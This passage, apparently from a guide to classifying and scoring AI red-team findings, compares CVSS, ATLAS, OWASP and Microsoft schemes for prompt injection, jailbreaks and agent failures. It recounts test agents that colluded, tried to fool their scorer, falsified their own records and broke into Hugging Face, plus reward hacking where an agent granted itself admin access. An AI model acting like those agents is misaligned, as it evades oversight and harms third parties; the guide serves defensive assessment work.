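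CVSS scores and Microsoft's severity ratings can also differ. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a Copilot leak with a CVSS score of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) describes another with a score of 7.5. Microsoft rated both Critical. An attacker could exploit either over the network without user action, and in both cases the harm to confidentiality was High. The CVSS scores differ only because of scope and integrity, which aren't among the conditions in Microsoft's table for data theft.

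The table doesn't account for how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds in 2% of attempts falls in the same row as one that succeeds in 60%. Microsoft does tell its reviewers to consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, and it counts an attack that infers private data only if the attacker can be confident enough of the answer. It doesn't publish a threshold for either judgment.

Microsoft also doesn't regard extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, although ATLAS lists it as a technique. A team that uses ATLAS to choose its tests could therefore report a successful attack that Microsoft wouldn't count as a vulnerability. The table is best read as Microsoft's policy for its own products, so the law firm might reasonably treat its system prompt as confidential if the prompt names clients.

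### Grading harmful content

Microsoft does not assign severity levels to harmful content. It decides only whether a problem is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the answer is and whether the information is already easy to find. Its categories include self-harm, hate speech, unfair treatment and offensive language, so a chatbot that swears and one that encourages suicide could both be in scope, with no ranking between them in the published table.

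Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that grading is difficult because harm is partly a matter of opinion, and judging it consistently requires a detailed policy that covers many situations. They consider the severity of ordinary security flaws straightforward to assess, but the two scores for the Copilot leak suggest that they overstate the difference. Still, scorers who differ about scope share a formula and can find the choice they disagree on, which people who disagree about an offensive joke often can't do.

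Microsoft's red team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms to the user by severity. Judges can then compare a reply with the examples instead of relying on their own reactions.

Suppose three people judge a chatbot's reply to someone who has just lost a parent. Two call the harm minor and one calls it severe. An average of "moderate" would match nobody's opinion, and it could hide the fact that the third judge is a psychologist who noticed something the others had missed. The team should record all three ratings and find out why they differ:

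- If the judges read the policy differently, the team can clarify it and ask them to judge again.
- If some of them lack expert knowledge, the expert's rating should count for more.
- If they disagree about what is acceptable, the product's owner has to decide, and the finding should still include the split.

Adding a language model as a fourth judge would help only with simpler cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could identify hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Their team has asked specialists to assess answers that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. Judges from one country may also miss an insult that is obvious to people in another.

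A proposed scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking avoids some of these arguments. Anthropic published an early draft in June 2026, when it restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. According to Quartz (2026), the draft has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

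IT Brief New Zealand reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. Help finding a software flaw is very valuable to an attacker before the flaw is public, but adds nothing once ordinary scanners can find it. Such a rating can therefore become outdated even if the model never changes, so it should include the date. The approach also wouldn't suit the distressed user, who gains no capability from a cruel reply but may be hurt by it.

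### The same answer, by accident

A model can produce harmful content because a user worked to get it, or because an ordinary user asked an innocent question. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge the accidental case "probably worse", even when the content is identical.

Content that harms the person who reads it can do more damage when it appears by accident than when someone deliberately elicits it. Someone who spends an hour jailbreaking a chatbot into describing suicide methods knows what he is asking for, while a grieving user who gets the same answer has had no warning and may be in a much worse state to receive it. Accidents can also reach more people. If one in every 10,000 ordinary conversations produces a harmful reply, a product with a million conversations a day will produce about 100 such replies daily without any attacker.

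The judgment is much less convincing for content that harms other people. Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous when someone seeks them out than when a student finds them by accident and closes the page. The word "probably" allows for such cases. A tester can handle them by asking who would be hurt and recording the actor next to the severity.

The success rate also means something different for an attack than for an accident. The team should consider how many attempts an attacker can make, whereas for an accident it should multiply the rate by the number of people who will use the product in that way. A failure in 0.01% of conversations may matter little in a tool for five lawyers but a great deal in a public chatbot.

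### Whether to use a single number

Very different findings can have the same score. If Microsoft had rated the Copilot attack as complex and kept its other choices, the score would have been 7.5, the same as NVD's score for a simple attack with narrower effects. A developer who saw only "7.5" couldn't tell the two attacks apart. CVSS scorers do publish their choices along with the number, so the developer could look them up. AIVSS is weaker here because OWASP makes recording the inputs optional.

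A decimal score also suggests more precision than the method has. OWASP accepts this criticism and tells users to go by the severity band and never to average scores, since going from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different, because they fall in different bands. That is hard to defend when half a point for one trait can move a finding from 7.1 to 6.7. When an input is doubtful, the tester can score the finding both ways and report both bands.

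Another objection is that people can't tell from a number what to do. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a few questions that lead to a decision. In GCVE's record of the Copilot leak, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, answers that there is no known exploitation, that the attack could be automated, and that the technical impact is total. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for agents, for use with AIVSS.

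Rating severity in words still requires judgment. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the technical impact was rated "partial" on the day the flaw became public. Three days later, CISA recorded it as "total".

The best argument for a single number is that a team with hundreds of findings has to put them in some order. *CORTEX* (2025) tries to improve the number by combining likelihood and impact with regulation, technical exposure and where the system is used, then running simulations to represent uncertainty and rare disasters. This could make the order more accurate, but it would be harder for a developer to trace a high score to something they could fix.

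The law firm's team could use the score to sort its findings and put a short explanation beside each one. For the email that forwards a client's letter, the explanation might read: "This attack is critical if it works. It worked in 3 of 149 runs. Any stranger can send the email, and failed attempts raise no alarm." The developers could then see why they should fix this problem before one that produces a rude reply in 60% of runs.

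## Classifying agent failures that have no attacker

Suppose a lawyer asks the firm's email assistant to get the other side's answer to a question by noon. The assistant attaches one of the client's private letters because it explains the question well. The other side receives the letter, as it would in an attack that used hidden text, but nobody tricked the assistant.

The team would struggle to record this with ATLAS. MITRE describes its techniques as things an adversary does, so an entry on stealing data through an agent's tools applies only when someone is trying to steal it. Microsoft's record fits a little better because its actor can be an ordinary user, but the lawyer didn't choose to send the letter and may not have known about it until afterwards.

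### Microsoft's failure modes for agents

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, came out of a failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers use this method on equipment such as brakes and pumps, listing how each part could fail and what would follow. The method doesn't require an attacker, since a brake can fail through wear as well as sabotage.

The taxonomy covers both security and safety, and it separates new failures from existing ones. New failures, such as an attacker impersonating an agent, are unique to agents, especially to systems in which several agents work together. Existing failures also affect simpler AI systems but do more harm in agents. One example is memory poisoning. Microsoft points out that a single successful injection is enough to affect an agent's later sessions.

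The split between new and existing failures shows a team that already tests chatbots which tests it can adapt and which it has to write. The split between security and safety is harder to apply to the lawyer's request. A leaked letter is a security impact, but its cause was the assistant's poor judgment, which a safety team would normally investigate. A company that sends each finding to either the security team or the safety team, but not both, could easily choose the wrong one.

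The seven categories Microsoft added in June 2026 cover compromised plugins and other components, hijacked goals, false claims between agents, images that mislead agents operating a screen, contaminated sessions, abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, and disclosure of an agent's inner workings. Microsoft describes the first six in terms of an attacker or something an attacker has compromised. But an agent can disclose its inner workings to anyone who asks which tools it has.

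Most of these failures could also happen by accident. The right-hand column below gives invented examples.

| Failure | With an attacker, as Microsoft describes it | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | The agent works towards a high test score instead of the skill the test is meant to measure |
| Session context contamination | Someone plants data early in a session to bias later steps | A lawyer mistypes a date, and the agent uses it in every later document |
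| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have | One agent passes on a request, and the next assumes that a person approved it |
| Memory poisoning | Injected instructions enter the agent's memory | The agent saves a one-time permission as a standing rule |
| Human approval bypass | An attacker wears the user down with requests | The user stops reading after 50 routine requests |

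Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. In some attacks, no single step clearly needed review, although the steps together caused harm. An agent working on a legitimate task could take the same sequence of steps.

Microsoft's recommended defences would help in both cases. They include splitting a combined action into parts before asking for approval, describing each part from the actual tool call rather than from the agent's account, and requiring more approval for actions that are hard to undo. The law firm could test these controls without knowing whether a future failure will involve an attacker.

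### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. The list, like OWASP's Top 10 for language models, mixes attacks with other kinds of failure. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) mostly concern attackers who plant false information or forge messages.

The category Cascading Failures (ASI08) doesn't require an attacker. The login software company Auth0 defines it as a single fault that spreads and grows across a network of agents. For example, one agent might misread a stock level, causing a second to order 10,000 unwanted parts and a third to pay for them.

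The closest entry to the lawyer's case is Rogue Agents (ASI10), which OWASP associates with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Published summaries differ on whether the entry requires an attack. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned" agents, while Auth0 mentions only compromised ones.

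The security company Aikido gives examples of both. One agent keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection, and another deletes backups because its task is to cut costs. Developers could address the first failure by making the agent more resistant to injection, but that wouldn't prevent the second, which requires a limit on what the agent may delete. The word "rogue" also suggests a hostile motive, but the cost-cutting agent can delete backups without one. A finding labelled ASI10 should therefore state whether the testers found any sign of an attacker.

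### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent" had attacked it, and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

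OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had a practice target in an isolated environment and had to prove success by obtaining a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

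Some of the tasks were probably impossible under those rules. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that weren't supposed to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

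Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. The scorer would have passed them if they had submitted the flags, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The table puts the incident into the fields of Microsoft's record.

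| Field | Entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's test environment, including two models and the package store; Hugging Face's servers | Partly, because two companies controlled the systems |
| Actor | About 700 agents, some 95% of them running an internal research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Poorly, because no person directed them and OpenAI could change them |
| Tactics | Initial Access, Credential Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Command and Control, Collection, Exfiltration | Well |
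| Weakness | Software flaws; leaked credentials; a store that let isolated agents communicate; training that had rewarded similar behaviour | Well for the software flaws, poorly for the training |
| Impact | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data | Well |

The tactic categories apply because the agents did what human intruders do. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its actions. The impact categories also apply, since a leak of private data harms a customer just as much when the intruder is an agent taking a test.

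### What the agents intended

Microsoft's record has no separate field for intent, but testers convey intent when they write "hostile user" or "scammer" in the actor field. Neither term describes these agents. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' abilities, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. This indicates that the company didn't plan an attack, but it doesn't explain what the agents were trying to do.

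The two investigations reached somewhat different conclusions. OpenAI writes that the agents looked for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how the scorer worked mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, since many were already confident their tasks were impossible. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

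An agent can pursue any of these aims while knowingly breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because it could help other agents cheat. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent declined because it judged the activity malicious.

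The agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that this was mostly meant to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed meant to deceive people. One of the most serious exceptions was a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

The evidence about motives comes largely from the reasoning the models wrote while they worked. The investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that the report mentions every important redaction.

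A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by recording three things that someone else can check, instead of intent: the task, the limits in the instructions, and what the agent wrote about those limits before it acted. For this incident, the entries might be "obtain the flag", "use only the specified flaw" and "described the attack as out of scope". A developer could then distinguish an agent that misunderstood a limit from one that understood and ignored it, since the two would probably need different repairs.

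### Who has mapped the incident

MITRE does not seem to have published an ATLAS case study of the incident. MITRE's summary of the October 2026 ATT&CK release mentions an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure but not the attack on Hugging Face. ATT&CK has separate records for groups of attackers and the software they use. A model that attacks without anyone directing it has features of both, so MITRE would have to decide where to put it.

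The security company Deepwatch has published a mapping to ATT&CK and ATLAS. It lists "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a term for attacks that seem to share a source. For Initial Access, it lists ML Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), because the attack on Hugging Face's data-processing system used a malicious dataset.

This is useful to another company that processes datasets from strangers, but both entries are debatable. Agents had found working Hugging Face credentials the day before the dataset attack, so Valid Accounts could also describe their first access. Listing a single agent also omits that hundreds shared discoveries, so a defender who read only that entry would have no reason to ask whether OpenAI could have reduced the damage by keeping them apart.

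### Treating the agent as the actor

The simplest way to classify such an incident is to record the agent as the actor. The rest of the record can then be filled in as it would be for an ordinary attack, and security teams can use it to look for the same techniques in their own systems. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and knowing the agents' motives would have made little difference to the containment.

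The drawback is that a defender can usually do nothing about an actor in an attack record except keep it out. OpenAI could do much more about its agents than Hugging Face could, including shutting them down and changing how it trained their successors. If OpenAI listed the agents only as actors, it would be classifying part of its own product as an outsider.

The entry would also leave out people's decisions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A record of the July incident should include that decision, because OpenAI can fix its rules for handling alerts even if it can't fully explain the agents' behaviour.

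### Treating the behaviour as the weakness

OpenAI could instead record the agents' behaviour as a weakness in its own system. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) believe that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a record that lists only software flaws would omit one of the main problems to fix.

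OpenAI's review of the models' training supports this approach. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator access to the computer and changed the time, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. This is reward hacking, one of the unintentional failures on Microsoft's 2019 list.

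Developers can also measure the behaviour before and after a repair. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's Codex product could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level.

That is a large improvement, but it might not be enough when many agents share what they find. If the improvement applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still take part. A single agent found both the leaked credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others then used its work.

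The behaviour is harder to name because CWE has no entry for it, and "insufficient safety training" would be as vague here as it was for Microsoft's image model. "Too persistent" would be misleading because OpenAI deliberately trained the research model to keep going on difficult tasks. A narrower description would be "when the permitted method fails, the agent tries to gain access to systems outside the task". This describes the behaviour without specifying its cause, and a developer can test whether a change makes it less frequent.

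### Using a separate scheme

METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes investigating the most serious incidents to find out what motives led to them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

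METR's *Frontier Risk Report* separates means, motive and opportunity, which could provide a structure for classifying these failures. In this incident, the means were the models' hacking skills, the motive included pressure to pass tasks that may have been impossible, and the opportunity came from the shared package store and missing safeguards. OpenAI could remove broken tasks and separate the agents more easily than it could remove hacking skills from a capable model.

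A separate scheme could include evidence that attack records usually omit, such as whether the task was possible and what behaviour earned rewards in training. It would also let researchers compare agents that cheat in harmless ways with those that break into other companies. However, it could split one incident between two databases. Hugging Face's security team might read about the intrusion and never learn that impossible tasks helped cause it, while OpenAI's training team might never see which controls failed.

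Motives are also hard to establish from outside. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the best evidence on that point comes from OpenAI itself.

Two linked findings would keep most of the benefits without a new scheme. Hugging Face's finding would list the agents as the actor and the company's software flaws as the weaknesses. OpenAI's finding would list the agents' behaviour, the shared store and the failure to act on the first alert as the weaknesses. Both would include the task, its limits and the agents' comments on them. A company that trains models could add METR's categories, but they would be less useful to the law firm, which can't retrain its assistant.

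The firm needs tests that contain no attack. For example, the team could ask the assistant to summarise a case file that the user has no right to open, then check the logs to see what it tried. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as tasks got harder and the agents had more room to reason. The team should therefore include tasks that the assistant can't complete within the rules, and give it plenty of time. A useful finding might read: "Asked for a closed file, the assistant used another lawyer's login in 3 of 50 runs. It had noted that the user lacked access."

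## Checking whether the labels and coverage counts can be trusted

Suppose the law firm asks an outside reviewer to check its team's findings before the firm pays for repairs. Each finding is labeled with a technique, a weakness and a severity, and a chart marks the ATLAS techniques the team tried. The reviewer can repeat an attack to confirm that it works, but also needs to know whether another tester would have chosen the same labels, and how much they can conclude about the assistant's safety from the chart.

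### Measuring agreement between two testers

The reviewer can ask two testers to label the same findings without consulting each other. For example, each tester could give one of three labels to each of 100 findings.

| Label | First tester | Second tester | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 | 60 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Jailbreak | 30 | 20 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |
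| Tool invocation | 20 | 20 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |

The testers agree on 70 findings. That sounds good, but two people who handed out labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 40. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

The testers' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa measures this on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. A widely used guide calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though its cut-offs are only a convention.

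A small sample makes kappa unreliable. With 100 findings, the 95% range around this kappa of 0.5 is roughly 0.35 to 0.65. With 30 findings, it would be about 0.23 to 0.77, so agreement could be either poor or good.

Kappa also drops when most findings get the same label. If each tester labels 95 of the 100 findings as prompt injection, they would agree on about 90 by chance, so 92 agreements give a kappa of only 0.16. The reviewer should therefore also ask for the raw agreement and the number of findings under each label.

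### How well people agree

The closest published evidence concerns ATT&CK. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) used two researchers, who divided up 83 incident reports and labelled 2,076 sentences, choosing from 211 techniques. They cross-checked a random tenth of the sentences, relabelled 981 where agreement was low, checked another sample and settled the remaining disputes in a meeting. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.68, and 49 of the 114 techniques they used stayed below their threshold of 0.7.

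In one respect, this makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because the researchers had relabelled nearly half the sentences. They also ignored sub-techniques, so they didn't have to make distinctions as fine as the one between direct and indirect injection. On the other hand, they had only a written report, while a tester who carried out the attack knows what happened. Also, 40% of the labelled sentences described more than one technique. The figures for rare techniques mean little, since 27 of the 114 techniques appeared only once.

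Discussion can greatly raise agreement between raters. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) used experts' scores to study how well models understand web attacks. Kappas for pairs of experts rose from between 0.22 and 0.41 to between 0.93 and 0.97 after the experts calibrated their standards.

A fourth expert then rechecked the scores, and agreement by a related measure was 0.85 on the main dataset and 0.59 on a second. Some of the near-perfect agreement may therefore have depended on habits the first experts had picked up from each other. The reviewer should ask for the figures from before and after any discussion, and preferably bring in someone who wasn't part of it. The study has no agreement figure for technique labels because nobody assigned them a second time.

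The labeler's expertise also matters. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents and reports a test in which three of its authors tagged the same five incidents. Their agreement index averaged 0.71. They disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Five incidents are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a security tester and a psychologist might label the distressed user's conversation quite differently.

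None of these studies used ATLAS or CWE labels, and a published agreement figure for ATLAS is hard to find. The law firm's team would have to measure agreement among its own testers separately for each field, because testers who agree on techniques may still disagree on weaknesses.

### Labels chosen by a language model

A team with hundreds of findings may want a model to label them. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their sentences. The best one got 21% of its labels right and found 23% of the labels it should have. A different model did better when it could consult passages from ATT&CK's documentation, getting 27% of its labels right and finding 41% of those it should have. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so a current model would probably do better.

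Some of the mistakes came from matching words. One report described an intruder who "staged" ransomware on each computer, and a model labeled this as Data Staged, a technique for gathering stolen data before sending it out.

The best of these models scored 0.22 unaided and 0.32 with documentation. Reported scores for several earlier tools were much higher, from 0.79 to 0.97 on the same scale, but Ryan and colleagues explain that those tools had an easier task, such as recognising only the 50 most common techniques. A vendor's claim of 90% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many labels its tool chose from.

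The OWASP list offers evidence closer to generative systems. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three language models to sort the 6,639 incidents they had collected for the new list, and people checked samples by hand. Of the sampled incidents filed under prompt injection, 93% belonged there, compared with 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

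The low figures are partly due to overlap between the categories. An attacker often extracts the hidden context to write a better injection, so both labels could fit the same incident. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI or a bypass of safeguards through images, all of which were candidate entries for the list. A rule that allows two labels might remove this kind of disagreement, but a better model wouldn't.

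OWASP's agent project also supplied 46 incidents it had classified separately, and the models' labels matched only 26% of those assignments. Both researchers lead the OWASP project behind the list, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

Another classifier in their study never used the option "out of scope", although about 38% of the hand-checked incidents belonged in no category. The law firm's form should include "none of these", and the reviewer should be suspicious if nobody has ever chosen it.

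Lambros and Wilson also report a kappa of 0.20, which measures agreement between the experts' ranking of risks and the ranking from the incidents, not agreement between labellers.

### One technique under two tactics

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft classify prompt injection as Defense Evasion, while MITRE classifies it as Execution in its record of the Copilot attack.

Each choice is defensible, but neither tactic's definition fits its example well. The instructions written on a picture got past a model's refusals, which is a kind of evasion, and Copilot carried out the instructions in the email, which is a kind of execution. But MITRE describes Execution in ATLAS as running malicious code in AI artifacts or software, and the email contained only prose. Defense Evasion is about avoiding detection, so it fits the picture attack only loosely, as it does a jailbreak.

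If a company combined the two organisations' records and counted findings by tactic, it might conclude that Microsoft's testers specialise in evasion and MITRE's contributors in execution, even though both had used the same technique. The law firm can avoid this problem with a written rule, such as choosing the tactic by what the attacker gained at that step. Two testers can then relabel a sample to check whether the rule works.

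### Labels that change between versions

Even a consistent tester's labels can differ from one year to the next, because the categories can change. On 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the Defense Evasion tactic in the part of ATT&CK for company networks with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Roughly, disguising a file is Stealth, and switching off the virus scanner is Defense Impairment. The July 2026 ATLAS file kept Defense Evasion, with a link to its former ATT&CK number, TA0005.

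A tester who used the current version of both catalogues that July might therefore have recorded the same disguised file under Defense Evasion in ATLAS and under Stealth in ATT&CK. A program that counts by name would treat these as different aims.

The same ATT&CK release turned two techniques for attacking industrial equipment, System Firmware and Module Firmware, into sub-techniques of a single new one. A team that had tried both would now count one technique instead of two, without having changed its tests. MITRE also sometimes reverses a change. In October 2026, it restored a mobile technique last included in version 11.

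Coverage percentages can also fall as a catalogue grows, even if the product is no less safe. A team that had tested 60 of the 112 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS in September 2025 could report 54% coverage. By July 2026 ATLAS had 178 entries, and the same tests would cover 34% of them.

To compare findings from two years, the reviewer should choose one version of ATT&CK and have someone relabel both sets from the written procedures. MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes to ATT&CK, so a program can find the affected labels. A person still has to decide which of two new tactics applies, and can't do that if the old record contains only a number.

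### What a fully coloured matrix shows

Teams often present coverage as a matrix with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique. A coloured cell means only that someone tried that technique. A fully coloured matrix therefore doesn't show that the system is safe, though readers may conclude that it does, especially if the tests found few failures.

The cells differ greatly in breadth. LLM Jailbreak covers many strategies and False RAG Entry Injection covers only one, but a single example is enough to colour either cell.

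A technique also gets the same colour whether it was tested thoroughly or tried once in a weak attempt. Suppose the assistant is vulnerable to each of 40 techniques, and each attack works 2% of the time. A team that tries every technique once has about a 45% chance of seeing no attack succeed. It could then truthfully report that it tried 40 techniques and none worked.

The team also decides which techniques count toward the coverage total. If it has tested 30 of 60 techniques, coverage is 50%. If it then excludes 20 of the untested ones as irrelevant, coverage rises to 75% without any new tests. The exclusions may be justified, so the reviewer has to read the reason for each one in the test grid.

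Attacks that the catalogue omits don't affect the coverage count. For example, a team could test an image generator against every relevant ATLAS entry without trying to remove the hidden watermark that identifies its pictures as AI-made.

The law firm could replace the colours with entries like these:

| Test | Runs | Successes | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email, aimed at leaking a letter | 149 | 3 | The assistant needs a repair |
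| Role play by chat, aimed at harmful content | 19 | 0 | The success rate could still be about 15%, and other jailbreak strategies remain untested |
| A poisoned data source that a tool reads | 1 | 0 | Almost nothing, since the success rate could be as high as 95% |
| Hidden text in a calendar invitation | 0 | None | Nothing |

The first three tests would look identical on a coloured matrix. The fourth would not show up separately, because it belongs in the cell for indirect injection, which the email test has already coloured.

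Defenders have a similar problem when they colour a chart to show which techniques their monitoring can detect, because a rule may catch only one way of carrying out a technique. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has introduced measures of the depth and quality of detection to supplement these charts. Testers could adapt the idea by recording how many versions of each technique they tried.

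### Comparing what frameworks cover

Published comparisons of frameworks give reviewers limited help in checking coverage. Krawczyk and colleagues compare ATLAS, AVID, OWASP's guide to AI security and several other sources, but only in words, without counting how many attacks or failures each one includes.

A single coverage percentage would be hard to interpret because the frameworks list different things. ATLAS lists attacks, while AVID also has categories for bias and poor performance. Google's Secure AI Framework and the guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency mostly recommend good practice. Someone who completed every item in that guidance would have checked for precautions without attempting any attacks.

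Even written descriptions need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues write that AVID doesn't currently cover deployment, but the report they reproduce about the film sentence has AVID's deployment label.

Incident data can reveal gaps in a framework, but the result depends heavily on which incidents the collection includes. In Lambros and Wilson's collection, 2,394 of the 6,639 incidents (36%) fitted none of the 20 entries that OWASP was considering. Many of these involved systems such as facial recognition or hiring tools, which the list was not meant to cover. The collection also contained almost no cases of poisoning an agent's memory or attacking it through its tool connections, which experts ranked fourth and seventh, so a framework built only from past incidents would probably have left both out.

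The law firm can check more directly, because its plan reserved about a tenth of the budget for people to attack the assistant without using the grid. If they find 20 problems and 6 have no suitable ATLAS label, the reviewer has good evidence that ATLAS alone is too narrow for this product, regardless of the coverage figure.

### Counting the techniques of 832 banned accounts

Technique counts can also mislead people about how dangerous an attacker is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used Anthropic's model Claude to help attack other targets. For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

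They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up signals about the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They chose addition because multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 13,873, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques |
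| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 560 (67%) |
| Accounts with some form of defence evasion | 84.4% |
| Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network | 54 (6.5%) |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 |
| Correlation between number of techniques and risk score | 0.27 |
| Accounts at medium risk or above, first and second six months | 33% and 56% |

A correlation of 0.27 means that the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The count was almost as poor a guide to skill. Anthropic reports, in a summary reprinted by IT-Online, that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

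The clearest case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind a spying campaign that the company disrupted in 2025. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar counts, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30 techniques, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to hacking tools so that the agent could run many stages of an attack and choose the next step itself.

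The type of technique was more informative than the number of techniques. Accounts that used Claude to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. However, Guru and colleagues write that their scoring gives such activities the highest risk weights, so part of this difference results from the scoring method.

The study as a whole has other limits. Anthropic designed the risk score and included only accounts with enough detail to map. The records cover what attackers asked Claude to do, which may be a small part of what they did. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also explain some of the rise in medium-risk accounts, and they give no figure for agreement between labellers. Their main point about counts is still persuasive, because a few cases like GTG-1002 are enough to show that the number of techniques an attacker uses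 is not a reliable sign of how dangerous they are.

Version drift also affected the study. MITRE had split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment five weeks before the results appeared, and the 84.4% figure alone doesn't show how many accounts would now fall under each.

### What ATT&CK left out

All 13,873 actions fitted an ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues argue that the framework does not cover what made the worst attackers dangerous. ATT&CK had no number for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, changes course as it learns more, or acts without a person's approval. They want new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and report that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

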